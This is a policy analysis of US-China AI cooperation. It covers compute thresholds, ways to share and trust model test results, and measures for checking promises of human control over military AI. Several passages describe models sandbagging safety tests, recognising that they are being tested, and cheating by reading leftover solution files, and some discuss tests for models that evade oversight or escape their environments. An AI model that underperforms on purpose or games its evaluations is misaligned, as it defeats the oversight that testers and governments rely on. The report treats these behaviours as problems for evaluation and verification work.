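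Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor more companies and smaller sites. Some experts want to raise it instead. The computing power used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

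A threshold would remain useful for longer if it were meant to identify the leading projects. The leading companies and governments will probably use better methods to build stronger models on their largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. A threshold would be much less effective at stopping others from later reaching a level of ability that both governments considered dangerous.

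## Sharing model test results without giving away secrets

Inspectors can estimate how much training a country has done by counting chips and measuring power, but someone has to test the resulting model to learn what it can do. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange testing practices, and said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is much easier than getting one government to believe the other's results.

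A government might claim that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. A company can prove that its model finds software flaws by presenting a previously unknown one that the model found. It is much harder to prove that a model cannot do something, since it may fail only because the tester prompted it poorly.

### What makes a result believable

To believe a foreign test result, a government needs to know that the testers had the right model, measured the real risk, got the model's best performance, and reported honestly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice on these problems from the government testing bodies of ten members, including the United States.

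Companies often run the same model in several versions, and compressing a model to save money can lower its scores. The network advises testers to record the version and settings, and to compare their results with the developer's published scores. Testers can't make that comparison for a secret model, so a government could present last year's model as its best. To prove otherwise, a rival would need something like the hardware checks proposed for data centres.

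A test can also measure the wrong thing. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions about viruses may be little help to someone in a laboratory, and it may have memorised the answers if the questions were in its training data. A study that compares people working with and without the model measures the danger more directly, but is slower and more expensive.

Elicitation is the work of getting a suitable performance out of a model. Testers rewrite the instructions, give the model more time to reason, let it try repeatedly, and decide whether to switch off its safeguards. A government that wanted a reassuring result could do this badly on purpose.

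Even an honest test leaves some doubt. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times in a row. If its true success rate were 3%, the probability of this would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The testers therefore cannot confidently rule out a success rate just below 3%. An attacker who made another 100 attempts on a model with that success rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some models may also perform below their ability in safety tests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report pointed to evidence that this has begun to happen, according to the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Models sometimes write that they are probably being tested, but the network's guidance warns that a model may have detected the test even if it does not mention it. A developer could then honestly report a score that was too low.

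Finally, a developer could alter a score, or run a test ten times and report only the result it liked. This is harder if the testers write down their method before they start and keep complete logs. Logs also help catch models that cheat, for example by finding solution files left in the test environment. But the logs from a test of dangerous capabilities contain the dangerous answers, so a government will be reluctant to share them.

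### Four ways to share results

The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

| Option | What a government discloses | What it could fake |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | How it designs, runs and marks tests | Whether it really uses those methods |
| Parallel tests on the same open model | Its methods, and scores on a model both sides can download | How hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities |
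| Results certified by a third country | Access to the model for the certifier, and a verdict for the rival | Which model it handed over |
| Tests in a jointly secured facility | A verdict | Which model it loaded |

#### Exchanging methods

Specialists could start with published documents such as the network's guidance. In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to explain how it tests for specific risks without demanding that the other adopt the same test.

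A description of a test can still reveal something about the model. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that if a developer says it has started testing for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that its models now pose that danger. A sudden increase in precautions could give the same impression. A government could mostly avoid this by testing every new model for the same list of dangers, since the tests would take place regardless of what the developer expected to find.

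#### Parallel tests and the international network

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B from the American company Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The uncertainty in the American score was half a point, so chance could not explain the difference.

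When the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together, they found that their programs extracted the final answers differently and set different length limits. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, where the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

These governments were friendly, their experts met every week, and the tests were easy and public. American and Chinese teams might have suspected each other of cheating. They could reduce the risk of cheating by exchanging digital fingerprints of their results before either side saw the other's scores, so that neither could change its own to match. They would still have to show each other their logs to find out why the scores differed.

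The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third dealt with agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its main part:

1. The organisers prepared 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Mandarin.
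2. Two AI models tried the tasks as agents, using simulated tools.
3. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely.
4. People made their own judgements, which the organisers compared with those of the models.

The larger agent model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%. The better judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Some agents identified the test as a simulation. The teams ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences mean little.

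The disagreements over marking could recur in a US–China test. Even people sometimes disagreed about what counted as safe, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. American and Chinese specialists would find it easier to agree on a test with a clear result, such as whether an agent took control of a computer. The network's third exercise also included hacking tests. Three members ran them, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

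No Chinese body took part in any of the three exercises, and China is not among the members listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed among the participants in the third exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not name it as a participant in the second either. The United States is still a member of the network. CAISI hosted a meeting in December 2025, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to doubt that the network was neutral.

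American and Chinese testers can both test the same open model to check whether they get the same results. Matching results would make a later report about a secret model easier to interpret, but they would not prove that the report was true.

#### A third country as certifier

A third country could test a closed model and tell the rival government only whether the model passed. Singapore is a strong candidate because it led much of the network's testing, works in both English and Mandarin, and has good relations with both governments. Britain's institute has more experience with frontier models, but Chinese officials would be less likely to trust a close American ally.

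The certifier would first need access, which the US government could deny to a foreign testing body with an export rule like the one it imposed on Anthropic's models in June. Even allies may want to limit what they share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case.

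A certifier that knew the weaknesses of both countries' models would attract both countries' spies. If it lacked the staff to test a model thoroughly, it might declare a dangerous model safe, and a government that trusted the certificate could be worse off than with no certificate.

#### A jointly secured facility

In a jointly secured facility, one country could test the other's secret model with secret questions. It might work like this:

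1. Experts from both countries inspect the building and its computers, and disconnect them from outside networks.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the testers load the encrypted questions.
3. The computers run the test and release only an agreed result.
4. Both sides watch as technicians wipe or destroy the storage.

A test result could carry very little hidden information. A score from 0 to 1,000 contains at most about 10 bits, whereas a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion, so nobody could smuggle out the model's weights in the score. The test equipment might still have a hidden flaw.

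This secrecy also makes the result less reliable. Under the network's guidance, testers should read the model's answers, particularly when it fails, to check whether it refused or misunderstood the task. If nobody can read them, a model that refused every question may look the same as one that did not know the answers. The two governments could let a few specialists read the answers inside the building, but the specialists would remember what they read.

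A developer could also bring a copy that it had trained to do badly in biology. Testers could compare the copy with the version on sale, but only if the model has been released. The Energy Department's secret tests of Anthropic's models avoid much of this trust problem because the government and the developer are from the same country.

### Who can test whose models

American specialists can download and retrain most leading Chinese models, but Chinese specialists cannot do this with the leading American models, some of which are not on sale. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners in a project that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. According to Brookings, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

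Chinese researchers are right, on technical grounds, that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model. Testers who can only send it questions are more likely to miss a capability than testers who can retrain it or examine its internal workings, and the developer can read the questions they send. A foreign government that receives only a summary learns even less.

American officials have good reasons to distrust a request for technology. A tester who collects thousands of answers from a strong model can use them to train a weaker one. Xiao writes that after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied American models this way. Access to Mythos would have carried a more immediate risk, because someone who tested its ability to find unknown software flaws could leave with a list of them.

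The two countries therefore have to agree on which model to use and how much access to give, not only on whether access is useful. An older closed American model would be a reasonable place to start. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese models only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. An American model that Chinese models had already matched would have fewer abilities to protect. Testing it would show whether the procedure worked on a closed model, though it would not tell Chinese officials what Mythos can do.

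American access to Chinese models has limits too. Chinese companies can keep their strongest models private, and a download says nothing about those.

### CAISI and CnAISDA

CAISI is the obvious American testing body for an exchange. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as the Chinese equivalent, but the two have different roles.

| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
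| Form | A small centre in NIST, the US standards agency | A network of existing Chinese institutions |
| Main work | Testing models and improving test methods | Representing China abroad and advising its government |
| Tests models itself? | Yes | No, though some members do |
| Relations with developers | Voluntary testing agreements with five leading companies | Apparently good, but less involved in their testing |
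| Power to stop a release | None | None |

CnAISDA started in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's leaders had credibly claimed government support but that its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

Three CnAISDA members test AI models: Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Some of their tests check for answers that harm China's image, while others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The Beijing academy would be an awkward partner because in 2025 the US government added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports.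 Shanghai AI Lab looks more suitable, and in July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

Asia Society and Xiao both describe an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI understands frontier models but cannot stop a release. In China, laboratories have much of the expertise, while the internet regulator, the security ministries and the state planning commission have the authority. If Shanghai AI Lab found that a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, it could not order the developer to withdraw it. American officials would not know whether anyone in the Chinese government had accepted the finding.

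Each government's delegation could include a testing body and an agency with authority, but this would also bring in people with other interests. Asia Society wants the dialogue to push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group of CnAISDA members. It also says US officials, including those from CAISI, have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists.

Xiao suggests that researchers meet online or in third countries, because some of them fear that joining an exchange could make later travel harder. Political suspicion is already affecting technical findings. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned internal use of Claude. American officials may distrust such findings for the same reasons Chinese officials distrust CAISI's reports on DeepSeek.

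### Which risks to start with

A shared test can teach the capability it measures. For example, a question about the hardest step in making a virus tells the reader which problem to solve. The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum have proposed separating biological test information into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see and what should stay private, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Canadian officials similarly advise testers to explain their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

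Biological misuse is probably the best first subject of the three main candidates. Neither government benefits if a terrorist can make a pathogen, and testers can base questions on harmless organisms that require similar laboratory skills. These questions are safer to share, though they measure the real danger less directly. Each government would still need to keep its most realistic questions secret, partly because they might reveal what its defence scientists know.

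An advantage of sharing test results on nuclear risks is that both countries already have nuclear weapons and want to stop others from getting them. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest area for an early technical exchange. The US Energy Department and Anthropic have developed a program that detects dangerous nuclear questions and are sharing the method with other developers. But American and Chinese officials would be very cautious about sharing test questions based on weapons design, especially after the spying accusations of 1999. They could instead compare how models respond to questions based on public information, but this would reveal less about the most serious risks.

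Cyber tests are more urgent and often easier to score, because an agent either breaks into the target or does not. They are also the hardest to share, because a new task may reveal an attack method that both countries' intelligence services could use. Tests based on flaws that companies have fixed are safer, but those flaws may be described in a model's training data, which would make the model appear more capable than it is. Xiao would start with both cyber and biological misuse. Asia Society considers cyber particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. The two governments could more easily begin with warnings about cyber incidents and leave detailed tests until later.

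Tests for loss of control may be easier to discuss than any of these. China Daily reported that Sheehan, at a Brookings event in October, suggested exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build test environments that models cannot escape. Guest and Williams also consider it relatively safe to share technical details of tests for abilities that could help a model evade human oversight. Developers would have to keep some of the tests out of training data, or their models might learn to recognise them. But sharing test methods would not give either government a weapon, and both need a way to detect models that fail tests on purpose.

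## Checking promises about military AI

American and Chinese presidents have made two promises about military AI. In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should be involved in major military action. Testing a model cannot show whether either government is keeping these promises, because that depends on how officers use the model.

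### What the words cover

The Lima promise is the clearer one. The White House wrote of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account echoed this, but neither text defines where the decision begins. A president who decides alone may still rely on software that detects the attack, estimates its size and suggests targets.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had simply passed the warning on, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to retaliate, but with much worse information.

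The Shenzhen promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America. Bessent described it three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne quoted. The closest Chinese wording is the general phrase Xi used in Washington in September.

| Wording | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision | Whether the human or the machine decides |
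| Bessent: AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only | How large an action must be |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | The launch of a major operation | What the machines may do after the launch |
| Xi: AI "always under human control" | AI in general | Whether control means approving each act or being able to stop it |

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the political consequences. A single drone that sank a coastguard boat near Taiwan would be a small action by number of weapons but a very large one by political consequences. "Involved" is even vaguer because it could describe a commander who chose the target or an operator who had five seconds to press a button. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the promise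 will work.

The wording also does not distinguish between AI that decides and AI that advises. According to an anonymous official cited in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, staff in the American campaign against Iran gave a generative AI system a list of possible targets and asked it to rank them. People then reviewed its recommendations and took responsibility for acting on them. This practice would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions. It is likely to spread. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command already uses Maven, a digital system for mission control, and that the Pentagon wants faster AI-enabled decisions.

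### American policy

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Its 2023 text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. It does not apply to cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

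On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The instruction is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also called for wider military access to frontier models. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

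The June memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. A law passed in December 2024 still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a nuclear order requires human action. The Pentagon may also have kept the old rule in classified documents. But a Chinese official who compared the public texts would find that the most specific American rule behind the Lima promise had disappeared.

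Congress may replace it. The Senate's draft of the annual defence law would bar the armed forces from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but it does not define human judgement in planning other attacks, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's text also requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The House committee wants Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would partly close the gap between decisions and advice.

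The Pentagon is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must pass a law to create the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if it does not.

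The approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and keep them supplied. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human control, though other rules could still require it. The command might be useful in talks with China because it would give Chinese officers one American headquarters to ask about uncrewed systems.

### What is known of Chinese policy

China has no published equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its armed forces write openly about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and attack. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, they displayed large uncrewed submarines and uncrewed combat aircraft, but outsiders learned little about how much these machines could do without an operator. The government has published very little about AI in its nuclear warning and command systems.

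China has supported human control of weapons in general terms but has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. A paper it gave to UN negotiators in 2022 listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expected. If a weapon must have all five, as the wording suggests, an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

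American officers tend to assume the worst about Chinese weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Schogol, a reporter for *Task & Purpose*, that China and other adversaries were developing weapons that would detect movement and fire automatically, while the United States was not using AI to replace people. The June memorandum similarly accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. These statements reflect what Americans believe about Chinese weapons and are poor evidence of what the weapons do.

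### Why an inspection would not settle the matter

Under the missile treaties, inspectors counted objects that took months to build. But a weapon that waits for permission may differ from one that does not by only a line of code or a setting. An operator could change that code or setting an hour after the inspectors left and change it back before their next visit.

The same vehicle can often run with full or partial autonomy. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some American weapons are technically capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. A Chinese inspector who took one apart would find the banned ability even if the weapon fully complied with American policy. Militaries also have good reason to include this ability, since an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator.

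Even perfect knowledge of the software would not show how much control the operator has. An officer can be involved in every decision but control few of them. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them mistakes. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each could finish the list in less than six hours. If the officer rejected ten targets, and all ten were mistakes, 40 wrong targets would still be approved.

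### Five measures and what each could prove

#### Exchanging doctrine and review procedures

The two sides could exchange their rules on who may authorise a weapon and how officials review new ones, along with the testing procedures that Kahl wants the armed forces to exchange. These documents would show what officers are supposed to do, but not whether anyone follows the rules in a war. The two sides could also use them to find out whether they mean the same thing by "control".

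The United States has published more than China, but it is secretive about how it applies its rules. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon had disclosed little about which weapons go through the review under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon could disclose how many weapons officials had reviewed and how many they had sent back, without naming the weapons. If officials had approved every weapon within a week, that would be useful for China to know, though it would reflect poorly on the review. Because Trump wants the directive reviewed yearly, the two sides would also have to repeat the exchange each time.

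#### Notice of exercises

In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a voluntary system for notifying each other of major military activities. They could extend it to exercises with large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. A notice might give the dates, the area and the rough number of vehicles. Each country could check much of this with satellites and ships, so a false notice would carry some risk of detection.

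Notice of an exercise makes the other side less likely to mistake it for an attack, but it does not show how much freedom the machines have. It could also provide cover for an attack, because a force that has gathered for an announced exercise is better placed to launch one.

#### Observed tests

Observers could watch a weapon respond to a stop command, a lost radio link or a civilian ship in its path. They would learn only that one vehicle, with one version of its software, behaved safely in the conditions the host chose, and the host could load different software the next day.

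A digital fingerprint of the tested software would help with this. If the fingerprint of a vehicle in service later matched, inspectors would know that the code was the same, but not whether the settings were. Armed forces update their software often, so honest governments would frequently fail the comparison. The United States would also object strongly to any foreign device that could interfere with a weapon. The June memorandum requires that no adversary be able to disable or degrade a military AI system, which would still allow a device that only records.

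Safety features are the best subject for an observed test. Both sides want a drone to turn back when it loses contact near a foreign ship, and neither reveals much by demonstrating that its drones do this.

#### Rules of conduct at sea and in the air

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972.

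- Ships had to keep well clear of one another and not interfere with the other side's formations.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
- Captains had to use agreed signals to announce what they were doing.
- Officers met every year to go through the incidents, largely out of public view.

The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. This makes it a good model for autonomous vehicles, since the rules would apply to how a vehicle moves, whatever software it runs. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, proposed such an agreement for autonomous systems in 2021.

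The United States and China agreed voluntary rules in 2014 and 2015 for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Those rules assume that a crew is there to answer the radio. New rules for uncrewed vehicles could require a signal that no one is on board, a contact who answers within a set time, a minimum distance, and a safe response if a vehicle loses its link to its operator. They would work better for boats than for aircraft, because aircraft leave less time to respond. Two drones 50 km apart, each flying towards the other at 1,000 km/h, would meet in 90 seconds.

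Rules of conduct cannot settle who has the right to be somewhere. In February 1988, while the 1972 agreement was still in force, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. China and the United States have many such disagreements in the South China Sea.

#### Sealed records of who authorised an attack

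The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control after an attack, in a 2013 paper on how governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. In outline it works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator did and who gave the order.
2. The armed forces send a digital fingerprint of the recording to an outside body, as AI laboratories could do with their logs, and keep the recording secret.
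3. If another country later alleges that a machine attacked on its own, investigators can ask for the recording of that attack and check it against the fingerprint.

A recording of the operator's decision to attack is stronger evidence than anything an inspector could learn from the weapon itself, because it concerns the actual decision. The victim knows when and where the attack happened, so an attacker with no matching record would have to explain why. The recording would also show how long the operator looked at the screen, which helps distinguish a real decision from a reflex.

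A matching fingerprint does not prove that the recording was genuine. Someone could film an officer pressing a button that was not connected to anything. Including in the recording an unpredictable number that an outside body had published a minute earlier would stop a government from preparing the film in advance, but not from staging it live. An enemy could also use the timing of the fingerprints to work out when attacks were under way. A government could hide this by sending a fingerprint every minute, most of them for empty records.

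The larger difficulty is that a government has to agree to open the recording. During a war it would probably refuse, since the recording would show what its sensors can detect. Sealed records are therefore more useful for a single disputed incident in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid escalation.

### Two uncrewed boats in the South China Sea

Suppose an unarmed American boat is mapping the seabed near a reef that China claims. A Chinese uncrewed patrol boat heads towards it. They are four nautical miles apart and each is moving at 20 knots, so they will meet in six minutes.

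1. The American boat follows the ordinary collision rules and turns right.
2. The Chinese boat's software keeps it between foreign vessels and the reef, so it turns the same way and blocks the path.
3. The American software classifies the repeated blocking as an attempt to ram, and speeds up to get past.
4. The Chinese boat treats the acceleration as a threat and jams the radio link. The American operator's screen goes blank.
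5. The boats collide. A Chinese ship tows the damaged American boat away.

Both governments have kept the Shenzhen promise in its narrowest form, because people sent the boats out and nobody launched a major operation. The American directive does not apply, since the American boat was unarmed. But no human decided on the collision, and each government can reasonably argue that the other side caused it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later, after diplomatic protests. That incident involved no collision or jamming.

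| Measure | What it could change before the collision | What it could show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine | American programmers would know that Chinese boats block but do not ram | Whether the Chinese boat followed its published rule |
| Notice | Both sides would expect uncrewed boats in the area | That the patrol was routine |
| Observed tests | Designers might have found the dangerous reaction earlier | How the tested version behaves, if that version was on board |
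| Rules of conduct | Both boats would slow down and turn away at one mile | Which boat broke the rule, from radar tracks |
| Sealed records | Very little | What each operator saw and ordered |

A one-mile limit would do the most to prevent the accident. It would give the operators four and a half minutes to take over before either boat broke the rule, and the boats would turn away even if the operators did nothing. But the limit would let China close an area to American survey boats by placing its own boats in the way. American officials would therefore also want a rule against blocking, and Chinese officials would probably reject one that seemed to recognise American rights near the reef. The two navies could avoid this dispute by agreeing only on jamming, lost links and speed.

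If the boats collided anyway, the radar tracks and the two sealed logs together would be fairly convincing evidence. Officials would still have to exchange them over the crisis lines between the armed forces before either side retaliated.

### The UN decision of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The decision leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

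The 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that before the meeting, Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and that activists blamed the military powers for the weaker result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically.

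The negotiations could be most useful to Washington and Beijing as a place to agree on definitions. If the text described what an operator must know and be able to do before an attack, the two governments could use that description in their own promise. They would have to arrange any checks themselves, and a definition broad enough for every member to accept might be no clearer than the word "involved".

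### Are the promises worth having?

Defenders of unverifiable promises can point to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but had no inspections. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's troops. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but the ban also gave officers who disliked gas a rule to cite and made any first use easy to condemn.

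A promise about AI could work in a similar way inside each government. A Chinese engineer who thought a weapon needed a human check could quote Xi. A US senator can ask why the Pentagon's rules are weaker than what the president agreed to. Allies can also repeat the standard set by the promise. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than human involvement. A presidential promise makes that argument easier to raise.

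One argument against such promises is that leaders may treat them as a solution. A president who has announced that humans will always be involved has less reason to spend political effort on notices or encounter rules. The vague wording also protects bad practice, because an army that approves a thousand targets in an afternoon can truthfully report that a human took part in every decision. If one side slows its weapons down to keep the promise and the other does not, the side that complies could lose battles. The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking decayed partly because it depended on intentions that nobody could check.

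This danger is much greater for the Shenzhen promise than for the Lima one. Leaders have a reason of their own to keep control of nuclear weapons, since a machine that launched them by mistake could destroy the leader's own country. Neither government gains much by cheating on the Lima promise, so it is believable without inspectors, at least for the final order to launch. In a battle between drones, however, the side that waits for a human decision may lose. Each government will expect the other to drop the Shenzhen promise in combat, and will design its weapons so that it can do the same.
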